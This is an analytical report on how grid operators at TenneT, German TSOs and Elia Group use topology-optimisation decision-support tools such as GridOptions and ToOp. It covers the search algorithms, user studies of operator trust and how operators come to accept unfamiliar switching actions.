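A trained agent is most useful when operators need an answer within seconds. In their 2024 paper on GridOptions, however, Viebahn and colleagues explain that operators use the tool in the evening, when they check the next day's forecasts for overloads, and can wait about an hour for the result. The tool covers nine substations, few enough for it to calculate every permitted topology.

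Another reason for not using RL may be that TenneT's grid model changes constantly, as the company's Davide Barbieri points out in slides published in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023). An agent trained on one version might need retraining for the next, whereas a search starts again from the new model.

GridOptions produces a plan with a topology for each hour of the coming day, whereas a competition agent picks an action every five minutes. An operator can therefore see an unusual configuration hours before having to switch to it.

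No plan may have more than three couplers open at once (a topological depth of three), and each busbar must keep at least two branches (lines or transformers) after a split. The two-branch minimum, like Rajaei and Cremer's rule, would forbid the split in the two-line example. The tool also discards any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

The tool then calculates the line flows for every remaining topology in every hour, with all elements in service and after each single failure. It uses the DC approximation, a simplified load-flow model that ignores losses and voltage differences. This produces far too many results to combine into plans, so a filter called Tetris selection reduces them. For each hour, the filter considers only topologies that keep every line within its limit. It first picks the topology that stays within limits for the longest unbroken run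 of hours. It then adds the longest-lasting topology available in the hour with the fewest picks so far, and repeats this step until every hour has enough options. A topology that is excellent in one hour but unusable in the next will probably be dropped.

GridOptions builds plans from the surviving topologies by treating the day as a network of possible steps from one hour to the next. Each step has a penalty, which is a weighted sum of line loading, open couplers and switching effort, and the route with the lowest total penalty becomes a plan. For example, the reference topology might have loadings of 80, 98 and 80 per cent over three hours, while a split gives 90, 85 and 90. Staying in the reference topology then totals 258 points, and splitting for the middle hour only totals 245 points plus the penalty for two changes of topology. At 5 points per change, the split has the lower total,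 255, but at 10 points per change its total is 265 and the tool selects the reference topology. GridOptions draws many random sets of weights and keeps the best few plans for each. It also adds every plan that holds a single topology all day.

To shorten the list one last time, the tool groups plans that switch at the same substations and keeps a few from each group, including the best on each objective, the best on average and those with the fewest changes. With four or five groups on a typical day, this leaves 20 to 30 plans. PowerFactory, the commercial program that TenneT already uses in operations, recalculates them with the full AC load-flow model before they appear on the operators' dashboard.

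### Why operators got a fixed list

Run this way, the tool would give operators a new set of plans every evening. Viebahn and colleagues thought the calculations could take unacceptably long. They also saw a risk of cognitive overload, because operators would have to work through every unfamiliar plan before using it on the real grid.

For the first deployment, the developers therefore ran the search offline on a large set of past days and reviewed promising plans with the operators before adding them to a shortlist. Each evening, the tool only recalculated the shortlisted plans for the next day's forecast. The paper gives once a month as an example of how often the shortlist would change.

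The paper does not measure the overload or compare operators with and without the shortlist. The shortlist reflects the judgement of developers who worked closely with operators. That judgement seems plausible because, at 20 to 30 plans a day, operators would see 600 to 900 a month, though many would resemble each other.

Untried plans can join TenneT's shortlist once operators have reviewed them, whereas a tool restricted to actions already in use would not expand the operators' repertoire. The shortlist makes new actions familiar in batches. Operators first discuss a new plan when no decision depends on it, then see its results every evening under different forecasts. By the time it is the best option on a congested day, they may have seen its results for twenty other days. This only works if plans stay on the list long enough, and replacing the whole list every month would lose much of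 the benefit.

Engineers could study each switching plan on the shortlist in advance, as with the competition agents' short lists. Those studies would have to cover stability, voltage and voltage angle, which Viebahn and colleagues name only as possible later additions to GridOptions. They consider voltage angle important because including it would give operators more assurance that a coupler can be switched.

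### Days that no listed plan fits

A list built from past days will work worst on days unlike them, such as after an unexpected line failure or after a new solar park has changed the power flows. If the search finds a suitable plan just after a monthly review, operators won't see it for another month, and a ten-day outage could begin and end in that time.

Timing can also cause a mismatch. A plan that opens a coupler at 8:00 doesn't help with an overload that starts at 6:00, unless the operator moves the switching earlier and rechecks the result. Plans with one topology for the whole day avoid this problem, but they keep the grid away from its reference topology for more hours.

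If no plan on the list works, operators can still devise their own or use redispatch. But this region has few redispatch options, so a shortlist without a workable plan may be a bigger problem here than elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this loss. It may be small on ordinary days, since van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent did just as well with a quarter fewer actions. It could be larger on rare days, which may account for much of the cost of congestion. TenneT could measure the loss by running the full search and the shortlist on the same past days and comparing the worst line loading. The offline part of GridOptions already does most of the work needed for this comparison.

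When every listed plan fails for the next day, the tool could run the full search that evening and offer only the simplest plan that works. An operator and an engineer would then have one unfamiliar plan to understand overnight, rather than thirty. This would use the main advantage of day-ahead planning, the time to check a plan, but it would not help with failures during the day.

### The reported gains

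Viebahn and colleagues report that plans with few changes at few substations can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. For a line at 115 per cent of its limit, a 10 per cent reduction would leave it overloaded at 103.5 per cent, while a 20 per cent reduction would bring it down to 92 per cent, so the size of the reduction can determine whether TenneT still needs redispatch. On one example day, loading exceeded the N-1 limit for many hours with the reference topology. A plan that switched two substations in the morning removed the overload in all but one hour.

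These results are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many days the 10 to 20 per cent range is based on or how often operators carried out a plan. It also gives no figures for the significant improvement it reports over the plans that operators often consider. Nine of the ten authors worked for TenneT or for the French company Artelys. The range is best read as what the tool's plans can achieve in calculations, since the actual relief depends on how often operators use them.

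### Several options instead of one recommendation

The GridOptions dashboard lists switching plans without recommending one. For each hour, it shows each plan's highest line loading, open couplers and substation changes, and it colours the hours in which the loading passes a warning level. One row always shows the plan in which every coupler stays closed. Operators prefer that plan when it is feasible, and they can see immediately when it isn't. They can open a plan to check the flows after each possible failure, or to see the new switch positions in the same graphical style as their existing control system.

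GridOptions offers several plans partly because the objectives conflict. The plan with the lowest loading may need three open couplers, while one with slightly higher loading needs only one. Viebahn and colleagues also point out that an operator may have information that was missing from the tool's calculations. If a maintenance crew is working at one substation, for instance, an otherwise inferior plan at another would be the better choice.

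The other reason is that the developers expected a choice of plans to keep operators in charge and so make the tool more acceptable to them. TenneT's operators were used to software that identified problems, and the developers didn't assume they would trust software that also proposed solutions. In his slides, Barbieri describes GridOptions as "meant to aid not automate" and says that operators must understand its solutions. The approach has some outside support. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, cites work by Antoine Marot of RTE in which operators engaged more effectively with AI that compared strategies than with AI that gave single answers.

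An operator given a single unfamiliar plan can only accept or refuse it, but one given a shortlist can choose a more familiar plan and see how much more loading it leaves. If an unfamiliar split brings the worst loading down to 88 per cent and a well-known one brings it to 95 per cent, choosing the well-known split is reasonable and still solves the problem. With a log of such choices, one could measure how much extra loading operators accept to stay with what they know.

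But offering operators several plans can leave practice unchanged, because there will often be a familiar one that is good enough. It also gives them more to read. GridOptions deliberately includes plans that use different substations, which gives operators a real choice but makes a new set of plans harder to absorb. The shortlist helps because operators can compare plans quickly if they already know most of them.

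Operators can still choose only from the plans that the tool and its developers have selected. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests letting operators enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the recommended ones.

### An exact planner in 2026

GridOptions samples its weights at random, so its shortlist can also omit good compromises, including the plan an operator would have liked best. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds all the good compromises, within set limits. It minimises four objectives that TenneT identified while developing GridOptions. The last column of the table adds what each objective ignores.

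| Objective | How the algorithm counts it | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst N-1 loading | Highest loading on any line, in any hour, after any single failure | Whether an overload lasts one hour or ten |
| Topological depth | Largest number of open couplers in any hour | Which couplers are open |
| Topology changes | Number of times the topology differs from that of the hour before | How many substations change at once, and any switching needed before the first hour |
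| Time away from the reference topology | Number of hours in any other topology | Whether operators know that topology |

The algorithm keeps a plan unless some other plan is at least as good on all four objectives and better on at least one. The remaining plans are Pareto-optimal.

Groeneveld and colleagues tested the method on one highly congested day, using TenneT's data for part of the Dutch grid. Each hour had about 20,000 to 39,000 available topologies, so there were roughly 10¹⁰⁶ possible sequences. The algorithm divides the day into blocks of consecutive hours with the same topology, so that it doesn't have to search every sequence. A 24-hour day has only 300 possible blocks. For each block, the algorithm finds the topology with the lowest peak loading across its hours. A plan's loading is that of its most heavily loaded block.

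It repeats this for every depth up to a maximum D, every way of dividing the day with up to L changes, and every choice of blocks in which to use the reference topology. The number of cases is

(D + 1) × Σ C(23, l) × F(l + 3), summed over l from 0 to L.

Here C(23, l) counts the ways to place l changes among the 23 boundaries between hours. F is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), which counts the ways to pick reference blocks so that no two are adjacent. With at most three open couplers and five changes, the formula gives about 3.3 million cases, which a computer can handle easily. The algorithm took less than three minutes for the day, excluding the load-flow calculations required beforehand.

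On that day, the reference topology's worst N-1 loading was at or above 100 per cent in every hour and reached 144 per cent in one. The best plan reduced the worst loading to about 80 per cent, with up to three couplers open and five topology changes. Simpler plans also stayed below 100 per cent, some with no more than two open couplers and some with a single change. None of these plans used the reference topology at any hour, because its loading was never below 100 per cent. A preference for the standard configuration can therefore conflict seriously with N-1 security. An operator who insisted on closed couplers that day would have had to use redispatch or other measures, or accept the risk of an overload.

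Plans with a single change may still require several switching actions, because the algorithm counts a change at three substations in the same hour as one change. It also doesn't count the switching needed to reach the first topology if the previous day ended in the reference topology. TenneT has another objective that counts the busbar operations between successive topologies, but Groeneveld and colleagues say their algorithm would have to be redesigned to include it.

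The algorithm found 163,807,652 Pareto-optimal plans but only 83 different combinations of results on the four measures, an average of nearly two million plans per combination. Much of this variety comes from hours that don't determine the result. If the worst block reaches 95 per cent loading, the other blocks can use any topology that stays at or below 95 per cent and respects the depth limit. In the worst block, only the topologies that tie for the best loading qualify. An operator could therefore use familiar configurations for much of the day and still have little choice in the worst block, so the large number of tied plans doesn't mean that an unfamiliar plan nearly always has a familiar equivalent.

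The exact results can also be used to test faster methods that offer no guarantee. Groeneveld and colleagues ran several versions of an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its better plans, for 30 minutes. The best version found 9 of the 83 combinations, and no version found a plan below 100 per cent. An operator using it could easily have concluded that switching alone would not solve the problem, when a plan with a single change would have done so. RL agents can't guarantee that there is no simpler plan either. If an operator rejects an agent's complicated plan in the belief that an easier one must exist, the exact method can check, at least for the failures and limits in its model.

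That model uses the DC approximation and assumes that the forecast is correct. The test covered a single day on which switching was especially likely to help. A result below 100 per cent doesn't guarantee acceptable voltages or stability.

None of the four objectives measures familiarity, but TenneT could use the method to estimate how much worse the results are when only familiar topologies are allowed. It could run the method once with every permitted topology and once with only those that operators have reviewed. If the best loading were 80 per cent in the first run and 84 per cent in the second, the restriction would have made little difference that day. If the figures were 80 and 110 per cent, TenneT would have a strong reason to ask operators to consider a new plan.

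### Whether the shortlist is still in use

Computing time, one of the two reasons for the shortlist, may be becoming less of a constraint. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made TenneT's standard security studies at least ten times faster. A similar gain for GridOptions would make it easier to produce new plans every evening, but operators would still need just as long to understand them.

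It is unclear whether operators still work from a fixed list. The 2024 paper describes the list as a feature of the first deployment. Koster, who observed work in TenneT's control room for a master's thesis, wrote in 2025 that the tool was at an early stage of development and that operators compared its options with their own judgement. In June 2026, Groeneveld and colleagues summarised how GridOptions works, describing the search for plans but not mentioning a shortlist. Whether the list is still used affects how to interpret the operators' ratings of the tool, because plans they have already reviewed are easier to trust than plans they are seeing for the first time.

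## How TenneT's operators used and judged the tool

TenneT's senior operators found GridOptions easy to use and were moderately positive about AI support. It is much less clear whether they have carried out plans that were new to them, because the published studies don't record which plans they used. The main evidence comes from a user study with all eight operators who use the tool and from a master's student's observations in the control room. Jan Viebahn, first author of the 2024 GridOptions paper, led the user study and mentored the student at TenneT, so neither source is fully independent. The tool searches for plans by calculation and is not an RL agent, although both papers call it AI.

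### Accepting a tool and accepting an action

An operator can use GridOptions every evening without ever carrying out an unfamiliar action. Suppose an operator opens it on 100 evenings, finds congestion on 40 and follows one of its plans on 30. If all 30 plans rely on splits that the control room has made for years, the operator has accepted the tool but not yet a new action. The operator may be reluctant to try one, or a familiar plan may have been good enough every time. Evenings when the best unfamiliar plan was clearly better than the best familiar one would help separate these explanations. If there were ten such evenings and the operator chose the familiar plan each time, either the operator avoids new actions or the tool leaves out something that matters.

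Conversely, an operator who dislikes software that recommends switching might still carry out a new split after testing it in a trusted simulator.

Carrying out a switching action also takes more people than consulting the tool. Koster says that at TenneT, senior operators take over serious congestion problems, while regular operators handle a region's day-to-day switching. Even a routine coupler movement requires coordination with people on site, because switching can endanger anyone working nearby. Some elements can't be switched remotely, and the GridOptions dashboard marks these because operators asked for it, according to the 2024 paper by Viebahn and colleagues. A senior operator might therefore drop a plan they like because nobody is free to drive to the substation.

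### Eight operators and eleven sub-tasks

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions in the control room with one operator at a time. In the first round, all eight senior operators filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance and worked through 11 sub-tasks. For each sub-task, the researchers noted whether the operator succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed.

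In the second round, the researchers recorded three of the eight participants doing a few broader tasks in their own way. The three participants then rated the tool's usability and their own workload. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent first-round results, so that inexperience with the tool wouldn't distort the ratings. They chose the third for weaker results, to check whether inexperience made a difference.

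| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 | The 11 sub-tasks |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 | Questionnaire on AI decision support |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 | Ten statements, such as whether the tool is easy to use |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | Six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration |
| Match with the expected way of working | 100 | 3 | Recorded steps compared with the designers' sequence |
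| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 | Recorded steps compared with each other |

None of the eight operators failed a sub-task. Four completed all 11 without help, two needed help only with the substation drawings at the end, and the other two asked for help more often. The paper gives a standard deviation of 6.1 for task success, which seems too low. If four of the eight operators scored 100 and the mean was 90, the standard deviation must be at least 10.

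Every user took part, so the task and trust scores cover all of TenneT's users at the time, though they may not hold for another control room. The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence because they come from three operators, two of them selected for being good with the tool. The third operator's ratings were also very favourable, which suggests, though only from one person, that the selection didn't matter much. The operators had also helped to shape the tool, which may have made their ratings more generous.

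All six measures are about the tool. Task success, for instance, shows only that operators can find a plan on the dashboard and read its details, not that they would carry it out.

The workload score of zero is the most puzzling result, because an operator who had to decide whether an unprecedented split was safe would surely report some mental demand. Either the plans in the test were easy to judge, or the operators rated the effort of using the dashboard rather than of deciding. In both cases, the score is poor evidence that unfamiliar plans are easy to understand, which was one of the developers' concerns when they introduced the shortlist.

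### Moderate trust and no bad plans

The trust questionnaire covered the operators' confidence in AI decision support, their familiarity with it and their willingness to use it daily. The operators had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. They were positive about what AI could do for their work, even though Viebahn and colleagues call them a "rather conservative" group.

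The score of 69.2 therefore reflects both willingness to use this kind of tool and general attitudes to AI. The paper omits the questions for lack of space, so it is unclear whether any covered plans that an operator had never seen.

The operators answered the questionnaire only once, so it also can't show whether their trust was rising or falling. Viebahn and colleagues explicitly leave open whether using the tool builds trust in people who start with little. They expect less trusting users to check the tool's output more, at least when their workload is low, and warn that results could differ under stress. Giving the same eight operators the same questions after a difficult winter would be an easy way to find out more.

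A bigger gap is that the tool never offered a poor solution during the test. If five of 20 proposals would leave too large a voltage angle across an open coupler, a careful operator would accept 15, and one who trusted the tool blindly would accept all 20. If all 20 were sound, both operators would accept every proposal, and the results wouldn't show which one was careful. A high acceptance rate for unfamiliar plans would be reassuring only if the same operators also rejected bad ones.

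Bad proposals can also damage trust over time. Koster cites research which found that an AI system's mistakes reduce trust by more than its successes restore it. If this holds in a control room, an early failure could seriously damage trust in a tool that suggests unfamiliar actions. Operators may have only that failure by which to judge a new split, whereas they have years of experience with familiar ones.

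### Whether the operators already knew the plans

The recordings give some indication of how familiar the plans were. From them, Viebahn and colleagues drew up a typical sequence of 20 steps:

1. The operator decides to check the next day for congestion, opens the tool and selects the data (steps 1 to 4).
2. The operator looks at the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed, finds the overloaded hours and opens a table to see which lines are affected (steps 5 to 10).
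3. If the default plan won't do, the operator displays the alternatives, picks the best one and checks its line flows (steps 11 to 18).
4. The operator opens the substation drawing to see exactly which switches to operate (steps 19 and 20).

Operators deviated only by sometimes skipping the last two steps, because they already knew the switching actions. At least some of the plans in the test were therefore familiar, and choosing a familiar plan doesn't show that operators are willing to try an unfamiliar one.

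Viebahn and colleagues don't explain how the operators knew the switching actions. The test may have used the shortlist from the first deployment, whose plans the operators had reviewed. They could also have known the actions from their own practice, or from opening the same drawing earlier in the session. The paper doesn't mention the shortlist, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether the plans came from it. If they did, the operators gave good scores to a tool whose proposals they had already approved, and they might respond much less favourably to a fresh set of plans every evening.

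Skipping the drawing makes sense for a plan that an operator knows well, but the operator could mistake a nearly identical plan for the familiar one. Two configurations of a substation can differ only in which busbar one line uses. The overview table counts only substation changes and open couplers, so both might look like the usual split. An operator would probably notice the difference when preparing the switching, but may have little time left to reconsider.

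The drawing is the most important view of an unfamiliar plan because it shows what someone would have to switch. Two operators had trouble only with the drawing and used the rest of the tool without help. If TenneT wants operators to consider new plans, improving the drawings would be a good place to start.

The 20 steps also include no check outside the tool, such as rerunning a plan in another system or calling a colleague about it. This may be because the researchers recorded only how operators used GridOptions, or because the operators' choices had no consequences.

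### Finding a remedy during a shift

Koster saw much more checking in real work. Koster observed the control room for TenneT's 110 and 150 kV grid during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, watching eight operators and questioning four of them, two senior and two regular, in quiet moments. This is a small amount of material, but it includes several congestion events, one of which Koster followed step by step.

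The loading on one grid element rose to 110 per cent. The operator studied the grid map for a possible backup before acting. Koster notes elsewhere that operators may temporarily accept N-1 loadings of 100 to 120 per cent, knowing that certain failures could then cause an overload. The forecast showed no congestion, so the operator suspected that the model had missed something.

The alarms at 120 per cent confirmed that the problem was serious. The operator devised two ways of rerouting the power and tested each in the control system, which calculated the effects of further failures. Neither solved the problem. Redispatch would have taken too long, and a forced shutdown seemed too risky.

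The operator then considered isolating a section of the grid. A test showed that this would remove the overload but leave the grid without N-1 security. The operator accepted the compromise, worked out the switching sequence and passed it to a regional colleague to carry out. Once the immediate danger was over, the operator arranged redispatch with two producers to deal with a surplus of 50 MW. The cause was a facility that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 MW.

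GridOptions played no part in this. The tool plans from forecasts, and the forecast had missed the problem, so distrust by the operator is unlikely to be the reason. TenneT runs its forecasts only every one to three hours, so they can go out of date between runs.

In this event, the operator drew possible remedies from their own knowledge of the grid and tested each one before choosing. Koster found that operators check both their systems' output and their own choices, because they bear the responsibility. Operators are therefore more likely to accept a plan they can test in their usual software than one they have to take on trust.

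Koster also observed that the operator relied strongly on established procedures. Under pressure, the operator monitored the loading, then tried switching, and turned to redispatch or shutdown only when switching had failed. Isolating part of the grid was not part of this sequence, and Koster reports that someone called it a "quick and dirty" fix. It wasn't entirely new, though, since Koster lists it among the measures operators can use in critical situations.

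Of everything published about TenneT, this event comes closest to a direct observation of an operator accepting an unusual switching action. The operator personally thought of a configuration that broke the N-1 rule, tested it and accepted it. This is one case, in an emergency with few alternatives left, but it counts against the idea that operators refuse departures from normal practice on principle. The operator might have been slower to accept the same isolation if a tool had proposed it, but the event gives no evidence on that.

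Testing two rerouting options by hand also leaves most possible topologies unchecked. A fast search might have found one that removed the overload and kept the grid N-1 secure, though none may have existed. But an emergency is a bad time to introduce an unfamiliar plan. Koster saw that during emergencies operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and extra information about longer-term issues hindered them.

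Koster's account of the observations includes no statement from an operator about believing or doubting a plan proposed by GridOptions, and no case in which an operator refused one. Koster found that operators compare the tool's options with their own judgement, which suggests that they are willing to consult it. The finding does not show which option they choose when the two disagree.

A log of unused plans wouldn't be enough to answer that either, unless it also recorded why each plan wasn't used. Some plans may have become unnecessary before anyone carried them out. Operators sometimes leave congestion alone because they expect electricity prices or the weather to resolve it. According to Koster, they also often wait to act on a plan until close to real time, when the forecast is more certain.

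### Asking operators whether they would switch

Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts at European TSOs for *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. They showed operators possible topologies, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" and turned the answers into constraints for optimisation software. The researchers come from Elia Group, TenneT and the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich.

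Unlike the scores in the GridOptions study, this measures willingness to carry out an action. But the question was hypothetical, and people may agree more readily to a switching action when no customers depend on it. The paper's summary gives no acceptance rate and doesn't separate familiar topologies from new ones.

The constraints it names are physical or practical, and unfamiliarity isn't among them. A topology shouldn't create overloads elsewhere or need too many switching actions, voltages and voltage angles have to stay within safe limits, and neighbouring grids have to be taken into account. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer can add a limit on voltage angle to an optimiser so that the tool stops proposing plans operators would reject for that reason.

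However, the method could easily have missed objections based on unfamiliarity. The researchers wanted rules that software could apply, and "we have never done this" is hard to turn into such a rule. An operator who felt uneasy about a new topology might also have given a more technical reason, such as the number of switching steps. Researchers could test this by showing operators pairs of topologies that meet all the constraints equally well, one familiar and one new. If operators chose the familiar one far more than half the time, that would show that familiarity matters in its own right.

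### A redesign that operators haven't tried

Koster used the observations to design a new dashboard based on GridOptions. Operators could pin several plans and watch how each performed as new forecasts came in. They could also limit a search to certain substations or lines, and see how far a new configuration departed from one they trusted.

Pinning seems the most useful of these for unfamiliar actions. An operator could follow an untried split alongside a well-known one for a whole day before choosing between them. If the untried split kept the loading lower through six forecast updates, the operator would have some evidence that it was robust. The split would still need the studies that a load-flow calculation doesn't cover.

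Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, adapt these ideas to the time available. They draw on two control-room sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. As an overload approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but there is less time to decide. The paper therefore proposes three ways of working:

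- A day ahead, the operator compares plans for different weather forecasts and commits to none of them.
- Later, when the forecast is more certain, the operator prepares a series of plans, each going further than the last.
- In real time, after an unexpected outage, the operator names a region and the tool searches it for a remedy in under five minutes.

In the example for the second of these, the operator notices that one substation configuration appears in most of the effective plans. The operator holds that configuration fixed and asks for the best addition at a second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator holds both fixed and searches again.

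Searching one substation at a time has an advantage for operators wary of new actions that Koster and colleagues don't discuss. An operator could begin with a familiar split and keep an unfamiliar one in reserve. Because the tool recalculates the flows at every stage, the operator would know what the first split achieves alone. This avoids the danger NESO described of carrying out only part of an optimal set. But the search can miss two changes that work well only in combination.

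No operator has tested these proposals in the published work. Koster presented the dashboard in two one-hour online sessions, one with a researcher and control-room expert from TenneT and the other with the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Staff shortages made it impractical to involve operators. Both experts considered the design feasible and liked being able to follow plans over time, which the engineer compared to watching a rain radar. The researcher found the panel for managing optimisation reports confusing. The sessions don't measure either kind of acceptance, because neither expert took part as a user of the tool.

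The engineer also questioned whether operators should steer the search as much as Koster proposed, arguing that a properly constrained optimiser should ideally work alone. That would spare operators work, and it fits well with turning their objections into constraints. But a plan that satisfies every constraint can still be new to everyone in the control room. An operator who had chosen the substations and watched the alternatives fail would at least know why the tool produced that plan.

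## Letting operators edit the proposal: topology optimisation in Germany

German TSOs already get most of the benefit that an optimiser could in theory get from switching. Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues (2024) ran an optimiser that chooses topologies and redispatch together on real planning data in *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*. In their example results, topology actions could in theory reduce the objective value, which is roughly the cost of relieving congestion, by 50.7 per cent. The topology actions the TSOs had planned for the next day achieved about 70 per cent of that reduction, with much less effort.

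If relieving the congestion without any switching cost 100, the TSOs' own plans would cost about 65 and the optimiser's about 49, a worthwhile saving of nearly a quarter. But the optimiser covered only some of the constraints that a real plan has to meet, so this saving is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. When Preuschoff and colleagues required each topology to stay in place for a minimum time, the optimiser's plans became more practicable but performed worse than the TSOs' own.

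The people who plan the German grid a day ahead clearly use switching, and only about 30 per cent of the theoretical gain depends on improving their plans. Even that share need not come from unfamiliar actions. An optimiser could achieve some of it by alternating hourly between two splits that the planners know well, though they would never switch so often. But two plans can achieve the same total with different substations, so comparing totals can't show how many of the optimiser's actions the planners had used before. Unfamiliar actions probably matter less in Germany than the 50.7 per cent figure suggests, but nobody appears to have measured how much less.

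### Fixing, forbidding and re-running

Gardner and colleagues, from the same institute at RWTH Aachen University, built their editing interface partly because this kind of optimiser tends to produce plans with many switching actions. The optimiser first selects a set of complete topologies, then picks one for each hour, together with redispatch and other measures. It can't change individual switches within a topology, so without editing, an operator who dislikes one substation's configuration has to accept or reject the whole topology.

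In the interface, the operator opens a topology and sees each changed substation drawn before and after the change. Clicking on a line moves it to another busbar. The operator can also remove an action or add one at a neighbouring substation. Before re-running the optimiser, the operator sets each hour to one of three modes:

- In static mode, the topology stays as it is and the optimiser recalculates only the other measures, such as redispatch.
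- In selective mode, the optimiser chooses among the topologies that the operator has ticked.
- In full mode, it chooses among all of them.

When operators fix or forbid actions, the optimiser has less to search. It also reuses most of its earlier input and repeats the slowest calculations only for edited topologies, so several rounds of editing are feasible.

### From 76 actions to ten

The test case covers midnight to noon on a late December day and uses a 120-bus grid modelled on the German grid expected in 2037. The plan with 76 topology actions reduced the objective value by 47.3 per cent, but Gardner and colleagues didn't expect operators to accept it. The table gives the label of the topology used each hour, before and after editing.

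| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's plan | 28 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 35 | 28 | 46 | 28 | 28 | 46 | 28 | 46 |
| Edited plan | 48′ | 48′ | 48′ | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |

The optimiser's plan changes topology nine times. From hour 6 onwards, it switches between topologies 28 and 46 five times. These topologies differ in ten places, so the five switches account for 50 of the plan's 76 actions.

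Gardner and colleagues did the editing themselves, without control-room staff:

1. They suspected that topologies 28 and 46 had much the same effect. They re-ran the optimiser with 28 fixed for hours 6 to 12, and then with 46. The objective value rose by at most 0.5 per cent, and 46 did slightly better, so they kept it.
2. They replaced topology 35 in hour 5 with 46.
3. They used topology 48 in hour 1 instead of 28.
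4. They edited topology 48 at one substation, giving it the configuration that the other topologies had there. This made topology 48′ and avoided moving three elements between busbars when the plan changed to topology 46. They used the interface to check that the edit didn't significantly change the flow into the 110 kV grid below.

The edited plan changes topology once and needs ten actions, 86.8 per cent fewer than the original plan. Its objective value is 0.2 per cent worse. If congestion cost 100 without switching, it would cost 52.7 under the original plan and at most 52.9 under the edited one.

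Hour 7 became much cheaper even though its topology had not changed. Thermal power plants can change their output only gradually, so an edit in one hour affects what they can do in the next. An operator who judged each hour separately could therefore misjudge an edit, so re-running the whole period is safer.

This is a very good trade-off, but most of the improvement didn't need an expert. An optimiser that penalised switching, as TenneT's GridOptions does, would probably have stopped alternating between topologies 28 and 46 by itself. The fourth edit better shows what a person can add, because it produced a plan that the optimiser could not have chosen from its own list.

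The edits also made the plan easier to carry out, but no more familiar. All its topologies share at least one reconfigured substation, so the grid stays out of its default topology for all twelve hours. An operator who rejected the original plan because nobody had ever run the grid that way would have the same objection to the edited one. The count of ten also leaves out the switching needed to leave the default topology before midnight and return to it after noon.

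### Limiting the work automatically

Preuschoff, Zirkel and Moser (2025), in *Bestimmung praxistauglicher Schaltzustandswechsel im Übertragungsnetz* (roughly, "Determining practicable topology changes in the transmission grid"), tried to make an optimiser's plans manageable without hand editing. Their method scores each kind of switching by effort, with 1 for operating a coupler, 4 for moving an element to another busbar, and 6 for switching a line. The total may not exceed 6 in an ordinary daytime hour, 2 at weekends, or 1 at night and at shift changes. A program then spreads the switching over the hours around each planned topology change and drops whatever doesn't fit.

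For example, a split might require moving two lines to the other busbar and then opening the coupler, for a total of 9. On a weekday this takes two hours, one to move the first line and one to move the second and open the coupler. At a weekend it is impossible, because moving even one line exceeds the limit.

In 350 simulated situations on a modified 118-bus grid, the program kept within the limits and reduced the amount of switching. Many situations needed more redispatch than under the original plan and others needed less, but the total energy redispatched fell. Preuschoff and colleagues attribute the lower total partly to how the optimiser used storage over time. Their program also had no information about how effective each action was, which they intend to add, so it could delay or drop an action that the rest of the plan relied on. Until that information is added, an operator who knows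 which action matters most could make better cuts than the program.

### How Elia Group moved from agents to a search

Elia Group, which owns the TSOs Elia in Belgium and 50Hertz in Germany, had hoped to use RL. In slides that TU Delft published in 2023, its data scientist Christian Merz lists three challenges in moving from the L2RPN competitions to a real grid: showing the business what RL could do, getting the real grid into the simulator and speeding up the load-flow calculations. Grid2Op was a good way to demonstrate RL but difficult to adapt to the group's grids, and inconsistent data made it hard to set up a training environment. Merz's next steps were to build a search as a baseline, then train and benchmark RL agents.

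Planners are now testing a search tool called ToOp, short for Topology Optimization. Elia Group has published its engine as open-source software. Its documented goal is to propose "(potentially) new topology strategies to the operators", so unfamiliar actions are part of its purpose. It is fast because its load-flow solver runs on graphics processors. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) reports billions of load flows per second on test grids, which does much to solve Merz's third problem.

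*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes how ToOp first lists almost every way of splitting each substation into two nodes, leaving out splits that would cut off part of the grid or that the switches can't produce. On one of the two real grids in the paper, this gives 168,596 actions at 67 substations, plus 318 lines and transformers that could be disconnected. On the other, it gives 19,070 actions and 145 possible disconnections. These lists are far longer than those of most competition agents, and they don't depend on what operators have done before.

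ToOp instead limits the size of a plan, which may split at most three substations and disconnect at most two lines or transformers. That still leaves about 10¹⁹ combinations on the larger grid. ToOp searches them with a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm like those Groeneveld and colleagues tested.

The ranking is the most useful part for a cautious operator. ToOp sorts plans into 552 groups by how many substations they split, how many branches they disconnect and how many elements they move between busbars. It compares plans only within their group, so a slightly better plan with three splits can't displace a plan with one, and planners can see what each additional step would gain. Like TenneT's topological depth, however, these groups don't reflect how familiar the actions are.

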